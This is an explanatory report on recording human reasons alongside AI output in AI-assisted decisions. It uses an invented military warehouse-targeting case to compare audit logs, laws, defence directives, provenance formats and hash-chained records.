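# Keeping Human Reasoning Traceable in AI-Assisted Decisions

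## What makes a decision traceable

A decision is traceable when someone who was not involved can reconstruct what evidence the decision-maker had, what any machine did with it, and why the person chose as they did. Courts, hospitals and engineering firms have long kept files for this purpose. These files become less informative when an AI system processes the evidence first and produces a summary or recommendation for the decision-maker. The file may then contain every document, every machine output and a signature, but not the signatory's reasons.

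Software that gathers, summarises, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides is called a *decision support system*. Early systems, which date from the 1970s according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), relied heavily on intricate decision trees. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) list three functions that such a system can perform, singly or together. It can describe (flag the relevant items in a mass of information), predict (forecast enemy troop movements, for example) and recommend (nominate a target). Some newer systems contain a *large language model*, an AI system that has learned from text to write summaries, answers and recommendations.

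Definitions of traceability differ in how much they demand. One engineering standard, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), defines it only as the degree to which one can establish relationships between things, such as a requirement and the task that fulfils it. Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, asks how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose. *From Consumption to Reflection* (2026) comes closest to the sense that matters for human reasoning, which is the ability to reconstruct how someone reached a decision. An organisation can link every item to every other, and so fully satisfy the engineering definition, but still be unable to do this.

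### A warehouse and three trails

The following case is invented. A staff officer at a military headquarters must decide whether a warehouse on the edge of a town is an arms depot. If she decides that it is, the building goes onto a list of possible targets. She has five source reports:

1. Drone images from three nights show covered lorries unloading.
2. An informant reports crates of rockets inside.
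3. In an intercepted phone call, a man mentions "the delivery" to the site.
4. A company register gives the owner as a seed merchant.
5. An aid agency's list, a month old, includes the warehouse as a food store.

A decision support system condenses the reports into one paragraph. It writes that several sources point to weapons storage and that the building has a commercial owner, but it omits the aid agency's list. The system recommends that the officer classify the building as an arms depot, and she approves.

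Three trails lead back from that approval. The evidence trail consists of the five reports and their *provenance*, the documented chain from a statement back to its sources and to whoever or whatever changed it on the way. If the informant had heard about the rockets from the man on the phone, two of the "several sources" would be one source, and a list of attachments would not reveal that without the chain behind each report.

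The AI trail covers the system's contribution: which reports it took in, which version of the software ran, and the exact summary and recommendation that appeared on the officer's screen. It also includes any explanation the system gives for its recommendation, even if the officer pastes it into her own report, because the system wrote it. In *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a post from Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), Stuart Nelson warns that AI-generated explanations can obscure the true rationale behind an output or hide its flaws.

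Only the officer can supply the remaining trail, which is her *rationale*, the reasons a person gives for a decision. She may have given the night-time deliveries a lot of weight, and discounted the seed merchant because armed groups use front companies.

The computer stores an *audit log*, an automatic record of who did what in a system and when. In the warehouse case, it might read: at 14:05 the system loads five reports, at 14:11 it produces a summary, at 14:12 it produces a recommendation, at 14:28 the officer opens both, and at 14:32 she presses "approve". With a copy of every text attached, this log fully records the evidence and the AI's contribution, but none of the officer's reasons. An officer who spent the last four minutes weighing the lorries against the seed merchant would leave the same five entries as one who pressed the button because eleven more cases were waiting.

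Better logging cannot close that gap, because the missing information never enters the system unless somebody types it in. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive record-keeping, in which software captures events and inputs automatically, from active record-keeping, in which people write down what the software cannot capture. Its example of active record-keeping is the note a programmer writes to explain a code change. The trade publication TechTarget similarly distinguishes an "audit trail" from a "decision trail", which records the evidence available, the sources the AI used, what the reviewer saw, what the reviewer accepted, rejected or edited, the policy that applied, and the owner of the decision. The list does not include the reviewer's reasons, apart from any comments the reviewer happens to leave.

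A *decision record*, by contrast, is the file that shows the decision, the evidence behind it, who made it and why. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, writes that organisations usually keep the inputs and outcome of a decision, but less often record which rule someone applied, to which material and within what limits. He states this as a premise and does not measure it. He adds that if nothing about a case was unsettled, there was no decision to record and an ordinary event log is enough. For example, if the officer had copied the warehouse from an agreed list of known depots, there would be no need to record her reasons.

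### Recorded, contemporaneous, faithful

Suppose the officer does write down her rationale at 14:35: "Night deliveries and informant outweigh company register." The rationale is now *recorded*, which means only that it exists outside her head. It is also part of a *contemporaneous record*, one made at the time of the decision and not reconstructed later. If she had written the same sentence three weeks later, in reply to a complaint, it might still be accurate, but by then she would know what the strike had hit and which reasons would look good. Brandes points out that a reader cannot tell a late record apart from a rationalisation.

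A *faithful rationale* states the considerations that actually moved the person. Writing it soon after the decision does not guarantee this. The officer can write about lorries at 14:35 even if she decided at 14:32 because of the recommendation on the screen. She need not be lying, since people may not know how far a machine's advice has swayed them. Experiments can test whether they know. Officers also sometimes decide for excellent reasons, know what those reasons were, and never record them.

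Faithfulness is the hardest of the three properties to establish. A reader can see whether a rationale is there, and a trustworthy timestamp shows when someone wrote it. But Brandes argues that any check that examines only the record gives the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form. Testing faithfulness therefore requires outside evidence, such as the cited items or a second record by a party the decision-maker does not control. In the warehouse case, the log could provide some of this evidence. If the officer writes that she studied the drone images but the log shows that she never opened them, there is reason to doubt her rationale. If the log shows that she did open them, her rationale could still be unfaithful.

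### What a trace is for

People consult a trace to hold someone responsible, to correct a decision, or to learn from it. A trace that serves one purpose well can be nearly useless for another.

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) take their model of accountability from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in which an actor owes an account to a forum that can question it and impose consequences. What the account must contain depends on the forum. A military prosecutor looking into the warehouse would want the officer's name and authority, the rule she applied, what she could have known at 14:32, and her reasons at that time. Knowing only that the five reports were in the file would not help the prosecutor much. In *Deciding under algorithms*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Geairon (2026) argues that judging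 an AI-supported attack afterwards depends on tracing how the available information was "interpreted, weighted, and integrated into the final decision".

To correct a decision, people need different information from the record, and they need it sooner. If the aid agency still stores food in the building, someone who knows this must be able to find out, before any strike, that the classification assumes otherwise, and must know whom to tell. The officer's name hardly matters for that. Two of the questions Brandes wants every record to answer serve this purpose: what must stay true for the classification to hold, and where can someone challenge it?

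Learning from past decisions requires many records in the same form. A headquarters that wants to know whether its officers rely too much on the system has to compare recommendations, software versions, officers' reasons and what the buildings turned out to contain. It also needs records of decisions that went well and recommendations that officers rejected, which a prosecutor would not ask for. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that developers re-test a system when after-action reviews show that its outcomes fall short of expectations. Reviewers can only identify the right fix if they can tell a fault in the software from a fault in the officer's judgement.

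How much faithfulness matters also depends on what the explanation is for. *Follow the Norm* (2026), which concerns rationales that AI systems write, argues that accountability judges the explanation an actor offers to the forum, because nobody can observe the inner process. The argument has some force for people too. If the officer wrote that the aid agency had left the building, and it had not, a superior can hold her to that statement whatever her real reason was. But the argument fails when the purpose is learning. If she deferred to the recommendation and wrote about lorries, her headquarters will retrain its staff in reading drone images without addressing the deference.

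The purposes can also conflict, since people who expect blame write defensively. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who reported a change in their organisation called it positive, according to Brandes's account of the survey, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records, or falsified them. Recording everything doesn't solve the problem either. Cobbe and colleagues caution that too much information, or the wrong kind, can obscure a process just as too little can.

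### Decisions as processes

A common safeguard is to keep a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve the system's output before it takes effect. (LASR uses the term more loosely, for any design that lets people supervise, intervene or override.) The warehouse case meets this requirement. But *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece in the US government technology trade outlet FedScoop, notes that a reviewer can satisfy it while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. The ICRC calls someone who launches an attack solely on the basis of such a system's output a "human rubber stamp".

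Two opposite habits make approvals and refusals hard to interpret. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output when other available evidence should have raised doubt, and the ICRC considers it particularly pronounced under stress. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting or discounting advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares both habits at the US Military Academy and among the general public, using a hypothetical target identification task. Neither habit shows in an audit log, where a biased approval looks the same as a considered one.

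Even an officer with neither habit depends on what earlier steps have given her. A 2022 article in E-International Relations describes decisions as the outputs of processes and compares those processes to recipes, where changing an ingredient changes the dish. Its example is the "decision point" in US Army doctrine, a moment at which planners expect the commander to make a key decision. Staff usually list the possible courses of action in advance, in effect in a spreadsheet, and match incoming events against it. If an AI system does this matching, it shapes the choice before the commander faces it.

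Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Force is used in the execution phase, but the decision to use it can originate in any phase up to that point. Developers make some choices even earlier, when they define general types of target.

People the officer may never meet chose the data feeds and decided which features suggest a depot. That morning, another program ranked sixty buildings and placed this one at the top, so she looked at it instead of the other fifty-nine. If that ranking was wrong, the error may have carried over into the summary and the recommendation. The ICRC warns that where several systems feed one decision process, a mistake in one can spread through the rest. None of this appears in a log that begins at 14:05. Cobbe and colleagues call one cause of such gaps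 "unwitting opacity", meaning that those responsible do not think to record the organisational steps.

Proposals differ on how far back a record should reach. Cobbe and colleagues want records kept at every stage, from commissioning the system to investigating its effects, so that a reviewer can put them together. Brandes wants readers to be able to understand each decision from a single record, made when the decision is issued, and the items it cites. From that record, a reader would learn why the officer classified the warehouse, but probably not why it was on her screen. An investigator could learn both from the records Cobbe and colleagues propose, given access to all the files and the time to combine them. The two proposals fit together if the officer's record refers to the earlier ones and someone has kept them.

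### What different kinds of evidence can show

Legal texts establish what an organisation must write down and who may ask to see it, but they cannot show that anyone complies. Technical proposals for record formats show that a file can hold a person's reasons alongside the machine's output. However, authors often test their formats on examples they made up, as Brandes mostly does, and these reveal little about what a tired officer would enter.

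Controlled tests have an advantage over archives because the researcher knows the right answer. Researchers can compare a summary with its sources and count what is missing, or give advice to one group and withhold it from another. But these tests are artificial, since participants in a hypothetical targeting task know that no real building will be destroyed.

Evidence about real files and real staff has to come from systems in use, and there is little of it from defence. Geairon notes that the military uses and technical parameters of these tools remain largely undocumented in public. Asylum casework, public administration and the courts leave more records, including complaints and judgments. These show what organisations recorded, but seldom what the official would have decided without the software. Their lessons apply only partly to a military headquarters, because caseworkers usually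 have more time and applicants can usually appeal.

Investigated cases are the most direct test of traceability, because an outsider has tried to reconstruct a particular decision and either succeeded or failed. But investigators tend to arrive after something has gone wrong, so their findings are weak evidence of how often records fail. Design experiments test whether a different screen or order of work makes people reason more, for instance by having the officer write down her own view before the recommendation appears. They can show that a design changed behaviour over a session or a few weeks, but it would take a longer study to show whether the officer still gave her view real thought after a thousand warehouses.

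## What laws and military rules require to be recorded

Laws and military rules can require the headquarters in the warehouse case to record what the software did, who answers for the decision, or that person's reasons. Most defence rules on AI cover the first two. Duties to give reasons come mainly from the law on civil officials, such as those who refuse housing or revoke permits, and that law rarely applies to targeting decisions.

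### What a commander knew at the time

The law of war does not require commanders to write down their reasons, but such a record is valuable to them because the law judges their decisions by how things looked to them when they acted. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg applied this standard in 1948 when it tried the German general Lothar Rendulic. In the autumn of 1944, his army had burned down most of the buildings in Finnmark, Norway's northernmost province, as it retreated. He expected Soviet forces to follow and wanted to slow them, but the large-scale pursuit never came. The judges accepted that the destruction might look unnecessary in retrospect, but held that they had to "judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". They acquitted him on that charge and convicted him on others.

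The ruling protects a commander who reached a faulty conclusion, but only if he had considered the factors and possibilities before him. An officer who presses "approve" without considering anything would therefore struggle to rely on it. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, trying General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, used a more objective test for attacks that harm civilians. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

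Neither judgment deals with software that stands between the commander and the evidence. In the warehouse case, the aid agency's list was in the system at 14:05, but the summary left it out. A prosecutor would argue that the list was available to the officer because she could have opened all five reports. Her counsel would reply that staff officers reasonably rely on summaries. A court could decide this more easily with a record, made at the time, of what appeared on her screen, what she opened and what she concluded from it.

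The main treaty rule on precautions in attack is Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. It does not require them to record how they did so, but a commander without a record has less evidence to offer if someone later questions the verification.

### The American directive and its limits

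US debate about human control of military AI often centers on the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is doubtful that the directive applies to the officer's software. The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and its definition includes functions that cue potential targets to operators or prioritize selected targets. The program that ranked sixty buildings did something similar, but the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The directive would apply if the ranking ran inside a drone's targeting software. It probably would not apply if the ranking ran on a headquarters computer that produces only text and lists, although a lawyer could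 argue that such a computer is part of a weapon's equipment.

Where the directive applies, the records it requires are about the weapon. Officials must document any finding that a system does not need senior review. The department's testing office sets standards for collecting data once a weapon is in service. Weapons must use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. The directive also names the senior officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons, once before development and again before use, but it exempts purely semi-autonomous weapons from that review. No clause requires an operator to record why she selected a target. The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required interfaces to give operators "traceable feedback on system status". The 2023 text replaces "traceable" with "transparent". Both words describe what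 the machine shows the operator.

The 2023 directive keeps "traceable" as one of five ethical principles for AI that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. Under this principle, relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it works, with auditable methods, data sources and design documentation. This covers part of what the first section called the AI trail, mostly the system's design rather than its output in a given case. The department could fully satisfy the principle without keeping a record of any officer's rationale. Newer rules follow the same pattern. An instruction on software that took effect in September 2026 requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

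The principle has more force for weapon systems, where the directive repeats it as a requirement, than for decision support, where a stand-alone summarising tool is covered by memoranda. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy adds pressure in the other direction by calling for an "AI-first" force and for military workflows to be redesigned around current AI, as Military Times reports. Nobody appears to have withdrawn the principles, but compliance is uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects about six tenets from a 2021 memo based on the ethical principles. Most had taken at least initial steps towards following them. Four said their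 projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that a memo lacks the status of a department instruction.

The survey covered a small sample of ten projects, some at an early stage, and the officials were reporting on their own work. It still gives some evidence of what happens in practice, and there is no comparable evidence for most of the other texts in this section.

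The directive may also change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. In mid-September Military Times still cited the 2023 text. A week after the memorandum was issued, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid rewrite. He asked what would reduce the risks if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The memorandum keeps commanders "responsible and accountable" for respecting civil liberties and privacy, but that provision does not specify what they must record. The memorandum also orders a separate policy, with reporting requirements, for AI in national security systems generally. That policy could cover decision support tools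 that Directive 3000.09 does not.

### What Congress has proposed

Congress has so far legislated more about AI models than about the decisions made with them. The legal research group LawAI notes that the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 set up a steering committee on advanced AI and required a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses.

A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 act goes further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the systems it covers to "maintain records of target selection data and logic". It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the draft covered the warehouse software, an investigator could learn which reports the system used and why it recommended the building. The requirement would not cover the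 officer's logic, because it applies to what a system must record and is listed with fail-safes and manual controls.

Even the machine's logic may be hard to record. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told a congressional hearing that it is difficult to reconstruct how some complex AI systems produced a particular recommendation, Military Times reports. A developer might then comply by storing inputs, outputs and scores without explaining why the inputs led to the outputs. The draft is also not yet law. In mid-November 2026, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the act, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

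The Pentagon must send Congress an annual report on civilian casualties, but the law does not specifically require it to say whether AI contributed to an incident. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding that information at a hearing where the cases before legislators included the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Under her proposal, Congress would learn whether an AI system played a part in a strike, but it would need a different kind of record to learn how much weight a person gave the system.

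### British and NATO policy

Britain's policy clearly covers decision support. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) lists as examples tools for developing courses of action, allocating tasks and planning logistics. It excludes common office software where the resulting material carries little risk. If the officer had used a general office assistant to condense the five reports, the exclusion should not apply, because a summary that helps to select a target is not low-risk. But the policy would be applied only if somebody noticed that she had used the assistant for that.

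The policy requires any document or image made with AI to carry a statement saying so, so a reader of the warehouse paragraph would know that software had helped to write it. Where a system advises an operator, staff should also identify alternative sources of information and their provenance. The stated purpose is to understand how much the AI may influence the operator's decisions. Of the defence texts discussed here, this provision comes closest to covering the officer's own reasoning. It could reveal, for instance, that officers in her post have no practical way to check a summary except through the same system. But it concerns operators in general and would not show what influenced one officer at 14:32.

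JSP 936 requires the ministry to state who is ultimately responsible and accountable for each agreed use of a system, and each major part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Where the risk is major or higher, staff should record why they chose AI over existing technology, and senior leaders must keep evidence of how they managed ethical risks. Both duties apply to the development and oversight of a system, not to individual decisions made with it. For important or risky decisions, an expert should make additional checks on the AI's output, but the document does not require experts to record what they found or users to explain why they followed the advice.

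The ministry has a practical reason for this emphasis on the system. It accepts that explaining an individual AI output in terms people understand can be difficult or impossible, so it relies on testing to establish how well a system performs overall. That reasoning is sound for the machine but not for the officer, who can usually say something about her reasons if someone asks her in time. The published text may not be the whole policy. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies an ethics tool made with the ministry's research laboratory, a second part, an ethical risk toolkit, is not available to the general public.

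The principles for responsible use of AI that NATO allies adopted in 2021 are more general. Under the principle of explainability and traceability, AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, with the help of review methods, sources and procedures. Another principle requires clear human responsibility. An ally can meet both with good technical documentation and a commander named as responsible.

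### Civil rules on AI and automated decisions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has more detailed recording rules than these defence texts, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act could apply if a police force used the warehouse software to sort evidence. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" uses, which include helping officials examine asylum applications and helping judges research facts and law. The EU has postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for such listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so there is no record of compliance yet.

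Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must normally keep those logs for at least six months, though a complaint or court case can easily last longer. The organisation must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires the system's design to help those people stay aware of automation bias and let them disregard or reverse an output. They have no duty to record why they agreed with an output.

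The Act requires more for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from that check. The log must identify the people who verified the result, but it need not record what either of them saw when comparing the faces.

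Article 86 comes closest to a duty to give reasons. A person who is significantly affected by a high-risk decision, and believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, can demand an explanation of the AI's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". An authority can hardly give an honest explanation unless somebody knows what role the AI played, so the article creates an incentive to record it. But the article does not require a record made at the time of the decision, and an authority might piece the explanation together after the request arrives.

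A tool that only summarises may also fall outside the high-risk category. Article 6 exempts some systems that perform a preparatory task, provided they do not materially influence the outcome. A software company could argue that condensing an asylum file is preparatory work. An opponent could reply that omitting one paragraph of testimony from the summary can decide the case without the caseworker noticing. Whether the exemption applies would depend on how the tool affects decisions in practice, which is hard to establish without records of those decisions.

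The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, human review must be more than a token gesture, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and the organisation should record in its impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers define that phrase further.

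Neither law prescribes a note of the reviewer's reasons. Such notes would nevertheless help an organisation show that its reviewers did more than approve.

The US Department of Homeland Security bars its staff from relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or denials of government benefits. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised directive now lets the department's chief AI officer waive its requirements, including this ban, where law and government-wide policy allow. That officer must document the technical and operational reasons for any waiver. The provisions MeriTalk describes do not explicitly require staff to record their reasons for ordinary decisions made with AI help.

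### Reasons given at the time

Courts that review civil officials' decisions were dealing with late and false reasons long before regulators considered AI. The leading American case began when managers of a utility company bought its shares during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them benefit. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that the precedents the commission had cited did not support its order. The government defended the order on other grounds, but the Court would consider only the grounds on which the commission had acted, so it sent the case back. The commission reached the same result for new reasons of its own, which the Court accepted in 1947.

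Under *Chenery*, an agency that approves an AI-assisted decision without giving reasons cannot defend it in court with a justification that its lawyers or software wrote afterward. It can make a new decision and explain that one. The rule gives agencies a reason to record their rationale when they decide, but it does not test whether that rationale reflects their actual reasoning.

*United States v. Morgan* (1941) makes that test harder. The Secretary of Agriculture had set the rates that market agencies could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. Lawyers then questioned him in court about how he had reached his conclusions, including how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with subordinates. The Supreme Court held that he should never have faced those questions, and compared him to a judge, whose private deliberations are protected. A 1936 decision in the same dispute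 had established that the person who decides must consider the evidence, but that competent subordinates may sift and analyse it first. An AI summary is only partly analogous to the work of such a subordinate, because a subordinate can testify about what he left out and why.

The protection has exceptions. Courts allow inquiry into an official's thinking after a strong showing of bad faith, and sometimes documents expose a false reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The department said it was adding the question because the Justice Department had requested it to help enforce voting rights law. The evidence showed that the Commerce Secretary had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court called the stated reason contrived. The judges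 could see this because they had emails and other evidence of how the decision was made, as well as the official explanation.

English courts are also wary of late reasons. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), the council had refused to house a family and given its reasons in a letter, as the law required. When the family challenged the refusal, an officer gave the court a different reason. The Court of Appeal held that judges may accept later evidence that clarifies the original reasons and, in exceptional cases, evidence that corrects or adds to them, but should be very cautious. It did not let the council replace its original reasons with new ones. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so this protection is strongest where a statute requires them.

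These cases are a good model for military record-keepers but rarely bind them. The American statute on judicial review of agencies excludes military authority exercised in the field in time of war, so the owner of the warehouse could not use *Chenery* to have a court examine the officer's reasons before a strike. The owner also receives no letter stating those reasons.

### Summaries and prompts as official records

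Archival law applies to defence ministries, although its purpose is to preserve records rather than review decisions. The US Federal Records Act requires every federal agency to adequately document its decisions and essential transactions. It defines records as recorded information "regardless of form or characteristics", so an AI summary, or the prompt a user typed to get it, can be an official record. Whether an agency must keep the summary or prompt depends on what it contains and how it is used.

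US National Archives regulations require an agency to keep drafts and working notes if somebody both made them available to colleagues for official purposes and included unique information that helps explain how the agency reached its decision. Suppose the officer typed "summarise these reports, focus on weapons". That prompt could explain why the summary omitted the aid agency's list. But if she never showed the prompt to anyone, it might not qualify as a working note that must be kept, while a summary that she forwarded to her commander probably would. The agency could then lawfully keep the summary and delete the prompt, which is the best explanation of the omission.

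An agency can close that gap by writing its own retention rules for prompts and outputs. However, the saved prompts would contain the officer's instructions to the machine, which are only indirect evidence of her reasons. The same regulations require agencies to document substantive decisions that officials reach orally or electronically. An agency could apply that duty to AI-assisted decisions and require a short written rationale for each, but the regulations do not specify how much reasoning the document must contain.

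## How a record can hold human reasons beside AI input

None of these rules specifies a format for a record that contains both an officer's reasons and a machine's summary. Engineers have proposed several. Most are based on tools for tracking data or monitoring software, and they cover what a program did in much more detail than why a person agreed with it.

### The decision as a graph

Many proposals build on PROV, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013 for describing where things come from. Its data model, *PROV-DM*, describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An *entity* is a thing, such as a report. An *activity* uses or produces entities, as when a program condenses five reports into a summary. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility. According to W3C's *PROV Primer*, the records can also cover whatever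 influenced an object without producing it.

Named relations connect the three. This is the warehouse decision from the first section, drawn with the standard's own relation names and an invented version number:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising run, 14:11 | `used` | Reports 1 to 5 |
| Summary | `wasGeneratedBy` | Summarising run |
| Summary | `wasDerivedFrom` | Reports 1 to 4 |
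| Summarising run | `wasAssociatedWith` | Decision support system, version 3.2 |
| Approval, 14:32 | `used` | Summary and recommendation |
| Classification as arms depot | `wasGeneratedBy` | Approval |
| Approval | `wasAssociatedWith` | The officer |
| The officer | `actedOnBehalfOf` | The commander |

A reader can start at the classification and follow the links back to the approval, the summary and the reports. The run loaded five reports, but the summary drew on only four and left out the aid agency's list. The approval has no direct link to any report, because the officer opened only the summary and the recommendation. Software can log most of these links automatically, but not `wasDerivedFrom`, because somebody has to compare the summary with the reports to see which ones it drew on.

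The graph does not yet contain the officer's reasons. PROV can record her note as an entity and the writing of it as an activity associated with her, but the standard has no category for such a note. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites an earlier finding that PROV's vocabulary lacks "specific classes to describe motivations for a particular course of action". Two headquarters could therefore store reasons in PROV under different labels, and a program searching their files for decisions without reasons would have no common label to check.

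### A complete record of the warehouse decision

Suppose the headquarters changes one step. The software still produces its summary at 14:11 and its recommendation at 14:12, but it hides both until the officer has read what she wants of the reports and written down a first view. Her record might then look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and time | Warehouse classified as an arms depot, 14:32 | Software |
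| Authority | Named staff officer; may classify buildings, may not order strikes | Headquarters |
| Sources available | Reports 1 to 5, each with its version and origin | Software |
| Sources opened | Reports 1, 2 and 5, between 14:12 and 14:25 | Software |
| View before AI output | "Probably a depot. Night deliveries fit the informant's account. The aid agency's list worries me." (14:26) | Officer |
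| AI output shown | Exact text of summary and recommendation, on screen from 14:28 | Software |
| Model and instructions | Version 3.2, with the full instructions it received | Software |
| View after AI output | "Depot, and more confident. I had counted two sources for weapons; the summary mentions several." (14:32) | Officer |
| Reasons | "Night deliveries and informant outweigh company register. Armed groups here have used seed merchants as fronts." (14:35) | Officer |
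| Dissent | "'The delivery' could be seed. Nobody has established whether the informant saw the crates himself." (14:31) | Duty analyst |
| Doubts and conditions | "The summary omits the aid agency's list, which is a month old. Ask the agency before any strike. If it still stores food there, withdraw the classification." (14:36) | Officer |

The two views are the most useful part for an investigator because they show that the officer became more confident after she read the word "several". The investigator can then check whether one source was counted twice to arrive at that word.

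The comparison has limits. Her view might have changed because she had six more minutes to think. AI had also influenced her first view, since another program had put this warehouse at the top of its list that morning. And the entries are only her own account of what influenced her.

Software and the headquarters' files can supply everything in the table except the two views, the reasons, the dissent, and the doubts and conditions. If the officer skips those, the record will be a very good audit log without the human reasoning behind the decision.

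### Making later changes visible

Courts distrust reasons that appear after a complaint, so it helps if an organisation can show that nobody has changed a record since it was written. The usual method relies on a *hash function*, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string. Changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different text that gives the same string.

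In a *hash chain*, each record's string also depends on the string before it:

h(i) = H(record(i), h(i−1))

Here H is the hash function, record(i) is the i-th record, and h(i−1) is the preceding record's string. The first record uses an agreed starting value.

Suppose the officer's reasons are record 9, and after a disastrous strike somebody adds a sentence claiming that she telephoned the aid agency. Anyone who recalculates h(9) will get a string that differs from the stored one. If the forger also replaces the stored h(9), the mismatch moves to record 10, because the system calculated h(10) from the old value. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate and replace every string from h(9) to the latest.

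*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small open-source program that records AI-assisted work in this way. In each of 2,000 trials, an automated test edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an event, and the program detected every change. As Nakrani acknowledges, this result follows from the mathematics, and the trials only confirm that the code works. Recording an event took about 22 millionths of a second, so speed is no reason for a headquarters to do without a chain. The program can also store the hash of a source document instead of the document itself. This suits classified material, because the record can, without storing the image itself, prove which version of a drone image the software used.

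A forger who controls the storage can still recalculate the whole chain, and AuditWeave does not yet defend against that. Keeping the latest string somewhere the forger cannot reach would expose the change. If the headquarters sent it to an inspector in another command every evening, a rewritten chain would no longer match the inspector's copy. The copy would also reveal if someone had deleted the last few records, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. And it would prove that the officer's reasons existed by that evening, which a timestamp from the headquarters' own clock cannot do.

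Genuine corrections need to be recorded separately. In Solozobov's format, nobody may alter a sealed record, and later information goes into a new record that refers to the old one. If inspectors later find sacks of seed in the warehouse, they add that finding in a new record and leave the reasons from 14:35 unchanged.

No chain can show that those reasons were true when she wrote them. AuditWeave assumes honest entry, and it will protect a false reason typed at 14:35 just as well as a true one. A record in any format shows what an outsider could reconstruct, but not whether the rationale is faithful.

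### Whether the formats require reasons

Solozobov's Decision Event Schema has the most detailed list of fields. It stores each decision as one structured file, with groups of fields for the inputs, the logic, the other systems involved, data quality, any human intervention, and time. Ten fields are required, including the output, a timestamp and a yes-or-no entry for whether a person overrode the system. An organisation can choose how much more to keep. Solozobov estimates 200 to 500 bytes for a routine event and 5 to 20 kilobytes for a full record, but has not measured a working installation.

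The organisation's label for a decision determines whether the file must contain reasons. A decision labelled "human decision" must have a name and a rationale, but one labelled as a model output needs them only if somebody overrode it. Suppose the headquarters logs the warehouse recommendation as a model output and the officer approves it. The override entry is "no", and the file passes every check without her name or her reasons. The schema does list "approval" as a type of override, so a careful headquarters could log her approval there and would then have to include a rationale, but the schema doesn't require it to log approvals this way.

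This rule could also give busy officers a small but constant incentive to agree with the system, because they have to write an explanation only when they disagree. A headquarters that wants to know why its officers follow the system would need to require reasons for approvals too, at least for serious decisions.

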